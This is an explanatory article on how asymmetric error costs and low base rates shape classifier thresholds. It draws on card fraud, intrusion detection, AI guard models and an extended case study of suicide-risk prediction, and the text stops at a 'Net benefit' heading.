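# Asymmetric error costs and how they distort classifier training for rare catastrophic events

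## Thresholds, base rates and the cost of each kind of error

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Banks run classifiers over card payments to find fraud, hospitals run them over patient records to find people close to collapse, and AI companies run them over messages to their models to find the few requests for help with something dangerous. In many of these uses, the event that matters is rare and terrible, and missing it does far more harm than a false alarm. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the example of airport security, where searching an innocent passenger does far less harm than letting a bomb onto the aircraft. The usual response to such asymmetric error costs is to set the classifier to flag a case on slight suspicion. Cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with unequal errors,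 specifies precisely when that response is right, but it relies on assumptions that may not hold in a running system.

### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, a number that rises with the evidence that the event is real. A separate rule then turns the score into an action. This rule is nearly always a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores at or above it. "Flag" refers only to the classifier's output, not to any response that follows, such as blocking a payment, calling a nurse or opening a file for a reviewer. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the two steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is a probability of 0.5, but in an insurance example on the same page,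 the threshold that best serves the business is about 0.02.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of model. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares two models across the whole range of error costs. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, a naive Bayes model had an expected loss of 0.510 and a decision tree 0.375. When the share of flagged cases was set according to the costs, the loss fell to 0.188 for naive Bayes and 0.248 for the tree, so naive Bayes became the better model.

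### Four outcomes and two rates

If the event is real, the classifier either flags it (a catch) or fails to flag it (a miss, or false negative). If the case is harmless, the classifier either flags it (a false alarm, or false positive) or correctly leaves it alone. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the classifier flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A false alarm rate of 1% means that the classifier flags one harmless case in a hundred. The share of alarms that are false is a separate quantity, and for rare events it is usually very different from the false alarm rate.

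Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false alarm rate, because the scores of real and harmless cases overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with mammography. Suppose radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5%, and so find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act at 2% instead, they might find 95 of the cancers and alarm 50 of the healthy women. With the same images and the same skill, they have moved along a fixed curve of sensitivity against false alarm rate, which engineers call the ROC (receiver operating characteristic). To find more cancers without raising more false alarms, they would need better evidence.

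The fifteen additional cancers detected are out of 100 women with cancer, and the thirty additional false alarms are out of 100 women without it. Healthy women vastly outnumber women with cancer in any screened population, so there are far more than two additional false alarms for each additional cancer detected.

### Base rates and the share of flags that are real

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event really occurs. Together with the two rates above it fixes the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are real events. Bayes' theorem gives the relation:

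PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, where the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considered software that monitors computer logs for break-ins at a small installation, with a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by attackers. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of attacks at that rate, the genuine share would fall to 58%. If the false alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, the genuine share would be at most about 2%, even if the detector caught every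 attack. PPV for rare events therefore depends far more on the false alarm rate than on sensitivity.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 cases are real, a base rate of one in 10,000. The designers can run the same classifier at a narrow setting, with a higher threshold, or at a wide setting, with a lower one.

| | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
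| Catches | 90 | 98 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| PPV | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct at the narrow setting, and about one in a thousand is correct at the wide setting. These figures are not enough to judge either setting, because they do not reflect how serious each kind of error is.

### The optimal threshold

The standard treatment of costs is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which starts from a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of each of the four outcomes. Elkan requires that an error always cost more than the correct decision on the same kind of case, because otherwise the problem is trivial. For example, if flagging a harmless case cost less than leaving it alone, the best policy would be to flag everything. The designer should use the matrix and the probability that a case is real to choose the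 action with the lower expected cost.

Let p be the probability that the case is real, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and assume that correct decisions have no cost.

- Flagging the case goes wrong only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA.
- Leaving it alone goes wrong only if it is real, so the expected cost is p × C_miss.
- Flagging is at least as good when (1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss, which rearranges to **p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)**.

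The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, C_miss divided by C_FA. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The base rate does not appear in the formula because the probability p already accounts for it, so where real events are rarer, fewer cases reach the 1% threshold.

It can therefore be right to treat a case as real when it is probably harmless, so a low threshold or a long run of false alarms is not in itself an error. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same arithmetic to explain why panic, pain and cough so often occur needlessly. Suppose an animal uses 100 calories to flee from a noise, would lose 10,000 in a lion attack, and is completely safe if it flees. Fleeing is then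 worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Among noises that just reach that threshold, 99 in 100 come from something other than a lion, and Nesse considers the resulting false alarms normal.

Nesse's animal spends calories fleeing even when the lion is there, so a correct decision can also have a cost. Elkan's general formula accounts for this by replacing C_miss with the cost of missing a real event minus the cost of catching it, and C_FA with the cost of flagging a harmless case minus the cost of passing it. For the lion, these differences are 9,900 and 100 calories, which give a ratio of 99 and the same 1% threshold.

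Because only such differences affect the threshold, a badly built cost matrix can still yield the right threshold while making the total costs meaningless. Elkan found an example in a well-known German dataset on bank loans. Its matrix assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same either way. The matrix counted forgone profit as a loss but did not count earned profit as a gain. Anyone who wants to know whether a classifier is worth running at all, as well as where to set its threshold, has to measure every entry from the same baseline.

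### When the wider setting pays

In the million-case example, moving from the narrow to the wide setting catches 8 more events but adds 89,991 false alarms, or about 11,250 for each extra catch. The wide setting is therefore better only if one miss costs more than about 11,250 false alarms. A designer who puts that cost at 5,000 false alarms might still favor the wide setting because it averages about 1,020 false alarms per catch, without noticing that the last eight catches each added eleven times that many.

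The total costs, counted in units of one false alarm, show where each policy wins:

| Cost ratio | Flag nothing | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9,900 | 10,989 | 100,188 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 19,999 | 101,990 |
| 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 209,999 | 139,990 |

At a ratio of 99, flagging nothing costs less than using either setting. That ratio calls for flagging only cases whose own probability of being real is at least 1%. Only 0.9% of the narrow setting's flags are real, so it must include many cases below that threshold, and the right threshold would be stricter than the narrow setting. At a ratio of 1,000, the narrow setting removes four-fifths of the cost, while the wide one does slightly worse than having no classifier.

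The ROC curve explains why the last catches are so expensive. As Swets and colleagues show, its slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, that is, how much more often real events produce that score than harmless cases do. Between the narrow and wide settings sensitivity rises by 8 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 9, a slope of less than 1. A case in that band is slightly less likely to be real than one drawn at random from the original million. (It is still likelier to be real than the cases that even the wide setting leaves alone.)

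Hospital data show the same pattern, at a much higher base rate. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026), a study of deaths within 30 days among intensive-care patients, reports that flagging the riskiest 10 of every 100 patients identified 52% of the deaths, with a PPV of 0.55. Identifying 90% required flagging 37 of every 100, and PPV fell to 0.26. By these figures, the first ten flags produced less than one false alarm per death identified, and the next 27 produced between five and six. In a second hospital database, the 90% target required flagging 75 of every 100 patients, which the study calls impractical.

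Error costs and base rates conflict most when an event is both catastrophic and very rare. In *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan discuss inspections for cracks in aircraft wings. A missed crack may kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes one aircraft out of service, so a lenient threshold seems justified. But cracks are so rare that a lenient threshold produces an unworkable number of false alarms.

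### What the rule takes for granted

The threshold formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a classifier gives a group of cases an 80% probability, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains, 80% of them should turn out to be real. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a forecast which gives every case the base rate, 0.01% in the million-case example, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone make decisions. They also show that the rule can work without calibration everywhere. It is enough that cases scored above the threshold have a true probability above it, and cases scored below the threshold have a true probability below it.

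Calibration is hard to verify for rare catastrophes. To check whether cases scored at one in 10,000 come true at that frequency, someone must learn the outcome of tens of thousands of them. Classifiers that separate dangerous cases from safe ones well can still give inaccurate probabilities, and giving extra weight to rare events in training distorts those probabilities further. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models, which check an AI model's requests or answers for dangerous content. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at telling safe from unsafe, but their probabilities were less reliable. Even the best-calibrated model had an average gap of nearly nine percentage points between predicted and observed frequencies. An average over the whole scale doesn't show the error near 1%, but it gives little reason to trust a threshold set there by formula alone.

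The costs must also be known and, in the simple version, the same for every case, but often they are neither. In Elkan's card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of that payment, so each payment has its own threshold. Costs also depend on what a test is used for. Swets and colleagues describe how laboratories set thresholds on HIV tests for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes one pint. The same thresholds were then used to diagnose people, where a false alarm frightens someone and leads to further tests.

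The assumption that correct decisions have no cost leaves out the work that follows a flag. A correct flag prevents harm only if somebody acts on it correctly. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) includes this work by adding manual review as a third option, at a fixed cost per case. Review is then the best choice for a middle range of probabilities, and that range disappears if the cost is too high. The model also assumes that the reviewer makes no errors, no matter how many cases there are to judge.

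A low threshold conflicts most with the remaining assumption, that the cost of a flag does not depend on how many flags there are. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, the narrow setting of the million-case example takes about 840 hours of work and the wide setting about 8,340. An organisation with staff for only the narrow setting cannot get the 8 extra catches at the same cost per flag. It has to hire more reviewers, spend less time on each flag or leave some unread. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026), a review of software that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, advises hospitals to fit the threshold to their beds and staff as well as to the model's accuracy. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (2021) instead derives the threshold from the share of patients for whom the hospital wants alerts.

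Hiring more reviewers or capping the alerts can deal with volume if everything else stays fixed. The problem is harder when flags change the data and the attention that later decisions depend on. Flags determine which cases people investigate, and therefore which cases have known outcomes and can be used for training, although Swets and colleagues warn that the system under test should not influence the determination of truth. Flags also affect reviewers, who judge each case against the others they have been seeing and may stop looking closely when nearly all of them are harmless. Axelsson expected a security officer in that position to learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. When a safety classifier guards an AI model or supplies signals for its training, its false alarms also lead to refusals of harmless requests.

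## Why most flags are wrong when the event is rare: suicide prediction

Clinicians have tried for decades to predict which patients will die by suicide. A miss can mean a death, so they have strong reasons to flag patients on slight suspicion. Death registers later show which patients died, and few other fields have such a long record of how well classifiers perform on rare, terrible events.

Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, described how the rarity of suicide limits its prediction and argued that the same limits apply to any infrequent behavior or event. Suppose 50 of 10,000 psychiatric patients will die by suicide within a year, and a test correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of the others. It flags 40 of the 50 patients who will die by suicide and 1,990 of the 9,950 who will not. Only about 2% of the 2,030 flagged patients will die by suicide.

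A year later, Meehl and Rosen (1955) proposed in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that any psychological test must produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The invented test fails this standard because it is right for only 8,000 patients, while predicting that nobody will die is right for 9,950. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues confusing a test's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. A psychologist who made this mistake would hear that the test flags 80% of suicides and conclude that 80% of flagged patients will die by suicide.

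Meehl and Rosen's standard treats all errors as equal, an assumption that cost-sensitive learning drops. Compared with flagging nobody, the invented test avoids 40 misses but adds 1,990 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would accept that ratio if each false alarm meant an unneeded phone call, but they might not if it meant weeks on a locked ward.

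In *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny tested whether suicide could be predicted in individual patients. Staff examined 4,800 consecutive patients admitted to a Veterans Administration hospital, using most of the measures that earlier work had linked to suicide. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides and attempts, but every method of identifying individual patients failed. In *Pokorny's complaint* (2017), Nielssen, Wallace and Large report that 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false alarms, that more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group, and that all later prospective studies have reported similar results.

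In *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, an early dissent, Vanderplas and Vanderplas attributed the problem to relying on a single index. They constructed a rule from three variables that caught 70% of real cases with no false alarms, at a base rate of 100 in 100,000. But if the same rule wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless cases, it would raise 999 false alarms while catching 70 real cases, and its PPV would fall below 7%. Their argument therefore depends on whether combining many variables can bring the false alarm rate close to zero in practice.

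### What machine learning achieved

Researchers can now use programs to search the electronic records of millions of patients for combinations of hundreds of risk factors. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of such programs, covering 35 million records and 249,000 instances of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The table gives its pooled estimates. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

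| Outcome and study design | AUROC | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 5% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 5% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 9% | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 7% | 9% |

In the cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the classifiers missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die. Where a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one at the 95th percentile of risk. Many of these figures therefore describe classifiers set to flag only the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

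Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, measured how fast the PPV falls as sensitivity rises. They tested published models on about 330,000 visits to an Indian Health Service unit in the southwestern United States. At a sensitivity of 35%, the better model flagged 50 visits for each one followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. At 90%, it flagged 189. By the study's figures, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% took about 420 extra flags for each extra catch, the same steep rise as in the million-case example. For deaths by suicide, the model flagged more than 1,400 visits per catch at every sensitivity reported, but these estimates are very uncertain because the data included so few deaths.

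The positive likelihood ratio measures the quality of a classifier separately from the rarity of the event. It equals sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a real case than a harmless one. Multiplying the odds of the event before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. For example, about 2% of people treated in hospital for self-harm die by suicide within a year, or odds of 2 to 98. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 20 to 98, a probability of 17%.

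The pooled ratios in Spittal and colleagues' review ran from 6.5 to 9.9. They calculated what ratios of 10 and 50 would achieve in groups with different one-year base rates:

| Event within a year | Base rate | PPV at a ratio of 10 | PPV at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
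| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The choice of population matters far more than any likely improvement in the classifier. When screening the general population for suicide, a classifier five times as good would raise PPV fivefold. Running the existing classifier only on people recently treated for self-harm would raise PPV about 170-fold, though it would miss every suicide outside that group.

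Even the encouraging rows are optimistic, because clinicians mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks. Of people who leave a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% return to hospital for self-harm within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. At the four-week base rate, even a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a PPV of just 30%.

### Why case-control samples flatter a model

Some published models report much higher PPVs than these, usually because of how their samples were chosen. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who had the outcome with a chosen set of people who did not. Each group often makes up half the sample, so the base rate in the study is 50%. The pooled likelihood ratio for case-control studies of self-harm is 9.2, which gives a PPV of 90% at that base rate. Spittal and colleagues recalculated the PPV using a base rate of 2.1%, taken from the cohort studies, and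 got 16%.

Even after that correction, the case-control studies overstate accuracy. Sensitivity does not depend directly on the base rate, yet it was 82% in the case-control studies of self-harm and 46% in the cohort studies. Part of the gap may come from the choice of controls. One study in the review compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Distinguishing those groups is much easier than finding the few who will attempt suicide among many distressed patients.

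Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also note in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* that a model trained on a sample with too many real cases gives probabilities that are too high, unless the researchers reweight the sample to match the original population. A hospital that applied a 1% threshold to such a model would flag people whose true risk was well below 1%. Their review also found models that no clinic could use, because the studies chose both cases and controls from people who later had a hospital episode, and nobody can identify that group in advance.

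### The double whammy

Rarity also makes a good classifier harder to build. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) describes two obstacles: finding risk factors requires a very large sample, and the factors must then be implausibly strong to give a high PPV.

Suppose the outcome occurs in 1% of people without a certain risk factor and in 2% of people with it. If half the population has the factor, a study needs more than 5,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If only a tenth has it, the study needs more than 14,000. A model with many factors needs more data, and a common rule of thumb is at least ten events per factor. Fanshawe and Fazel cite one study that examined 2,978 factors with 222 events, and another that examined 272 factors with 33. Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged the sample too small in 77% of the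 model developments and validations they reviewed.

More data can solve that problem, but not the one that remains. Let p be the base rate, S the sensitivity and RR the relative risk, meaning the risk among flagged people divided by the risk among everyone else. Fanshawe and Fazel show that

RR = (PPV − pS) / (p(1 − S))

With a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 50%, a PPV of 10% requires a relative risk of (0.10 − 0.005) / (0.01 × 0.5), or 19. A PPV of 50% requires a relative risk of 99. Epidemiologists rarely find effects of this size. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a review suggesting that the best machine-learning methods for predicting suicide reach an odds ratio of about 12, which corresponds to a PPV of about 6% at 50% sensitivity. The cap on PPV is therefore empirical. A relative risk of 99 is mathematically possible, but no known combination of risk factors comes close to it.

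The same formula shows why a flag can have high sensitivity and an impressive relative risk and still be nearly useless. In *Relationship Between Hopelessness and Ultimate Suicide*, a cutoff on a hopelessness questionnaire caught 16 of the 17 suicides among psychiatric outpatients, and flagged patients were 11 times likelier to die by suicide than the others. With those values, the formula gives a PPV of about 1.6 times the base rate. For the PPV to be that close to the base rate when the cutoff caught 94% of the suicides, it must have flagged nearly six patients in ten. Most of the elevenfold difference came from the very low risk among unflagged patients.

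One way around both obstacles is to predict something more common, such as self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Fanshawe and Fazel doubt that this solves the problem. Most patients with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and clinicians may not change what they do in response to a prediction of an outcome they regard as less meaningful.

### Whether a low PPV makes prediction useless

In 2019 Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 suicide prediction models and found that most had a positive predictive value (PPV) below 1% for suicide death. They wrote that the models' "accuracy of predicting a future event is near 0" (quoted by Fanshawe and Fazel) and suggested that this might rule out any practical use. The epidemiologist Ronald Kessler replied that year that accuracy alone cannot settle whether a model is useful, because the value of a prediction also depends on how bad the event is and how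 well the response to a flag works.

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues calculated how high the PPV would have to be for prediction to be cost-effective. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor, a group in which about 15 in 100,000 die by suicide each year and about 174 in 100,000 attempt it. Each flagged patient had a short $76 assessment and was then offered either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment. They counted a program as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

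| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| PPV required, for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV required, for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The calls are therefore worth their cost even if only one flagged patient in about 1,400 would otherwise die by suicide. Ross and colleagues note that medicine accepts similar odds elsewhere. For example, US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat when their yearly stroke risk exceeds 0.6% to 2%. Three existing suicide models had sensitivities between 26% and 48% at a false alarm rate of 5%, with reported PPVs of 2% to 6% for attempts. All three appeared accurate enough to justify the calls, and some were perhaps accurate enough to justify CBT.

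The required PPV hardly changed when Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the assumed suicide rate in the population. With half as many suicides, the required sensitivity for the calls rose from 17% to 34%, but the required PPV stayed at about 0.8%. This is expected, because the threshold rule does not depend on the base rate.

The requirement is an average over everyone flagged, however, so a classifier can meet it even when its marginal flags cost more than they are worth, as in the million-case example. In the simulated population, the riskiest 1% of people had a 15% yearly chance of attempting suicide, the next 4% had a chance of about 1.4%, and the 5% after that had a chance of about 0.2%. A perfect classifier that flagged the top tenth would have an average PPV of about 2%, enough to justify even CBT. But half of its flags would go to people whose risk was far below the 0.8% needed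 to justify the phone calls.

The result also depends on how well the interventions work. Those estimates came from trials that mostly enrolled people who had sought emergency care, often after a suicide attempt. Nobody had tested the interventions on patients flagged by a model during routine care. If the interventions were half as effective, the required PPV would double. If the health system would pay only $50,000 per healthy year, a model would need a sensitivity of 57% to justify the calls, more than any of the three models reached. Ross and colleagues therefore recommended pilot projects and considered large-scale use premature. The expected benefit was also modest. At a sensitivity of 25%, the calls would prevent about 3% of suicides and CBT about 10%.

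Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, use this work to defend prediction more broadly. They argue that no single PPV can show that a model is useless, because PPV changes with the threshold, and the right threshold depends on the patient and the response. A low PPV may not matter if a high-risk label does no harm and the response brings other benefits. They prefer giving clinicians a probability to giving them a high-risk or low-risk label, and would judge models by calibration and net benefit, which weighs correctly flagged cases against false alarms at a chosen threshold.

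There is little evidence that current models meet those standards. The later review by Seyedsalehi and colleagues covered 167 models, of which only 14 had been tested on new data. Those 14 separated high-risk from low-risk people about as well as accepted models in other areas of medicine, and the review concluded that pessimism about suicide prediction is not evidence-based. But only five of the 14 performed well on both discrimination and calibration. Three of those five predict death, and two of the three came from one research group, whose models overestimated the risk of death two- to fourfold among the top 0.5% of scores. Errors in that range matter most, because a program that offers an expensive intervention to a few patients sets its threshold there.

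Spittal and colleagues accept that such models discriminate well overall but draw the opposite conclusion about their use. They judge that the algorithms fully meet one of 12 accepted principles for a medical screening program and partly meet another. They also reject using the algorithms to decide who receives scarce treatment, because most people who go on to harm themselves fall below the threshold and most people above it receive an intensive service they may not need. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm receive an assessment of needs, treatment of the risk factors that can be changed, and proven aftercare.

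Much of this disagreement disappears when patients treated in hospital for self-harm are considered separately from primary care patients. About 2% of the hospital group die by suicide within a year, ten times the PPV for suicide death that CBT required in Ross and colleagues' analysis. In the pooled studies of suicide, unflagged patients had about 0.6 times the odds of death of the whole group, so an unflagged patient in the hospital group would still have a risk of about 1.2%. By the standard of prediction's defenders, both flagged and unflagged patients should therefore be offered treatment, and the classifier's result would not change who receives the offer. That standard uses costs from American primary care, but the unflagged patients' risk is six times the required PPV, which leaves room for error. In primary care, only 0.17% of patients attempt suicide each year, a tenth of the PPV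 for suicide attempts that CBT required, so a health system that wants to offer CBT there needs some way to select patients.

*Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that national guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide, but that the assessments remain widespread.

### When the response is detention

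The defense of a low PPV depends on the responses being cheap, safe and voluntary. Ross and colleagues modeled interventions that patients could refuse, and estimated that 99% would accept the calls and 90% the therapy. A wrongly flagged patient who sees no need for therapy can decline it, which limits the consequences of the false alarm. Someone detained in a psychiatric hospital cannot decline. This case is realistic, since Spittal and colleagues name admission and close observation among the classic immediate responses to a high-risk label.

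About 0.5% of people die by suicide in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital. Suppose a third of those deaths fall in the first four weeks, as about a third of self-harm does. The base rate for those weeks is about 0.16%, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 has a PPV of about 1.6%. A hospital that detained every flagged patient for four weeks would hold about 62 people who were not going to die by suicide in that time for each one who was.

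Those 62 people would together lose nearly five years of liberty, while a single suicide can take away several decades of life. Comparing years alone, which might seem to justify detention, assumes that detention prevents every death and does no harm beyond the lost time. If detention only postponed half of the deaths, the hospital would have to detain twice as many people for each life saved. If the experience raised the later suicide risk of those detained by 1.6 percentage points, detention would cause as many deaths as it prevented. Ross and colleagues' model does not include such harms. It even omits the stigma of a high-risk label, for lack of data from primary care.

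Another objection to detention, which no count of years can answer, is that a person wrongly detained bears a heavy burden for someone else's benefit without having agreed to it. An unnecessary phone call, by contrast, takes only a few minutes of a person's time. Seyedsalehi and Fazel's argument depends on the condition that being classified as high risk is not harmful, which plainly fails for detention. They suggest a higher threshold for referral or admission when a patient has strong support at home. Their reply to the critics therefore holds for a safety plan, and probably for therapy, but it does not support detaining someone based on a score. Fanshawe and Fazel, who also defend a role for prediction, say that no one should allocate interventions by such a rule alone.

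Using one flag for several purposes is dangerous. A hospital may set a low threshold to decide which patients to phone, and record those above it as "high risk". A doctor deciding whether to detain a patient may then read that label without knowing that the threshold was chosen for phone calls. Laboratories made the same mistake when they reused HIV thresholds meant for donated blood.

### How far the lessons carry

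Rosen's claim that the limits apply to any infrequent event is arithmetically correct. A designer can usually raise PPV more by choosing where to run a classifier than by improving it, whether the event is suicide, fraud, an intrusion or terrorism. In each case, the designer can judge whether a low PPV is acceptable only by looking at what happens to the people flagged. But suicide prediction has advantages that many other uses lack.

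Most importantly, hospitals and death registers record suicide attempts and deaths whether or not a classifier flagged the patient, so researchers can count the misses. Haroz and colleagues, for example, found that the unit's existing screening had identified only 124 of 388 suicide attempts and none of the deaths. By contrast, a bank that blocks a payment does not learn whether it was fraudulent unless somebody investigates, and a company that screens messages for requests for help with weapons may never learn what people did after it let their messages through.

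Even a complete register shows only what happened after people responded to the flags. The psychiatrist George Murphy argued that effective treatment must already be preventing some suicides. "Prevention, however," he wrote, "generates no data". If every flagged patient received CBT and it halved the number of attempts, as the estimate used by Ross and colleagues implies, the classifier's measured PPV would also halve, because patients whose attempts were prevented would be recorded as false alarms.

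Suicide is also common compared with other catastrophes. Spittal and colleagues drew on 249,000 instances of suicide and self-harm, yet most of the individual studies were still too small. When a disaster has happened twice or never, there are too few real cases to train on under the rule of ten events per risk factor. Designers then have to train on stand-ins, and most instances of a stand-in never lead to the event itself, which is the doubt Fanshawe and Fazel raise about suicidal thoughts.

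Ross and colleagues could calculate a required PPV because they had prices for the assessment and the treatment, trial results on the treatment's benefit, and a conventional limit on what a health system will pay for a year of healthy life. Designers of classifiers for engineered epidemics or power grid attacks have no comparable figures for the harm of a miss, so the PPV they require depends almost entirely on the cost ratio they assume.

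## How the cost ratio is chosen

Designers without prices or trial results still have to choose a cost ratio, either directly or through another decision. They can estimate the harms, ask experts, work backwards from the number of flags their reviewers can handle, or set a sensitivity target and leave the ratio unstated.

### Where the number comes from

The harms are easiest to estimate when both errors have a price, as with a card payment. With catastrophes, a miss costs less than the whole disaster, though the two are easily confused. A missed case leads to disaster only some of the time, and catching it does not always prevent the disaster. Suppose a classifier flags requests for help with a weapon that could do $10 trillion of damage. If one such request in a million would end in an attack, and a flag would stop one attack in ten, a miss costs $10 trillion × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10, or $1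 million. With false alarms at $10 each, the cost ratio is 100,000. Both probabilities are guesses, and if each is wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the true ratio could be 1,000 or 10 million.

A designer can ask experts either how many extra false alarms they would accept to catch one more event, or how probable an event must be before they want a flag. The two questions are equivalent, so someone who would accept 200 false alarms should want a flag at a probability of about 0.5%. An expert who answers "200" and "5%" has given two inconsistent ratios, 200 and 19, and needs to revise at least one of them. Experts may also disagree with each other for good reasons, since a privacy lawyer and a police officer see different harms. Flores and colleagues would keep the ratio adjustable in response to human feedback.

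Many organisations set the cost ratio indirectly, by lowering the alert threshold until their reviewers have as many cases as they can handle. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, lists capacity, past policy and explicit losses as three starting points for setting an institution's tolerance of false alarms. Capacity is a legitimate consideration, but relying on it makes the cost ratio depend on the staffing budget. If traffic doubles and the staff does not, the threshold has to rise, which lowers the implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, even though each miss does as much harm as before.

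The cost ratio is even harder to see in a sensitivity target such as "catch 90% of events", because the ratio it implies depends on the classifier and the population. Reaching 90% added between five and six false alarms for each extra event caught in the intensive-care study, but about 420 in Haroz and colleagues' data on suicide attempts. Two hospitals that adopt the same target may therefore be placing very different values on a miss.

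### Recovering the ratio from a threshold

Anyone who knows the threshold can work out the ratio behind it, provided that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. Rearranging the threshold formula gives

cost ratio = (1 − threshold) / threshold

A radiologist who acts once the probability of cancer reaches 5% treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 2%, the ratio is 49. Nikolopoulos derives thresholds of 4% to 9% for predicting loan defaults, which imply that a missed default is about 10 to 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

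If the scores are not calibrated, the designer can bound the ratio using counts instead of the formula, by comparing the chosen setting with its neighbors and dividing the change in false alarms by the change in catches. In the million-case example, the narrow setting raises about 111 false alarms per catch compared with flagging nothing, and the wide setting adds about 11,250 for each further catch. Choosing the narrow setting over both alternatives therefore implies a ratio between about 111 and 11,250. This range is broad, but it can expose a contradiction. If the designer also says that a miss is 50,000 times as bad as a false alarm, either that statement or the setting is wrong.

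### Net benefit

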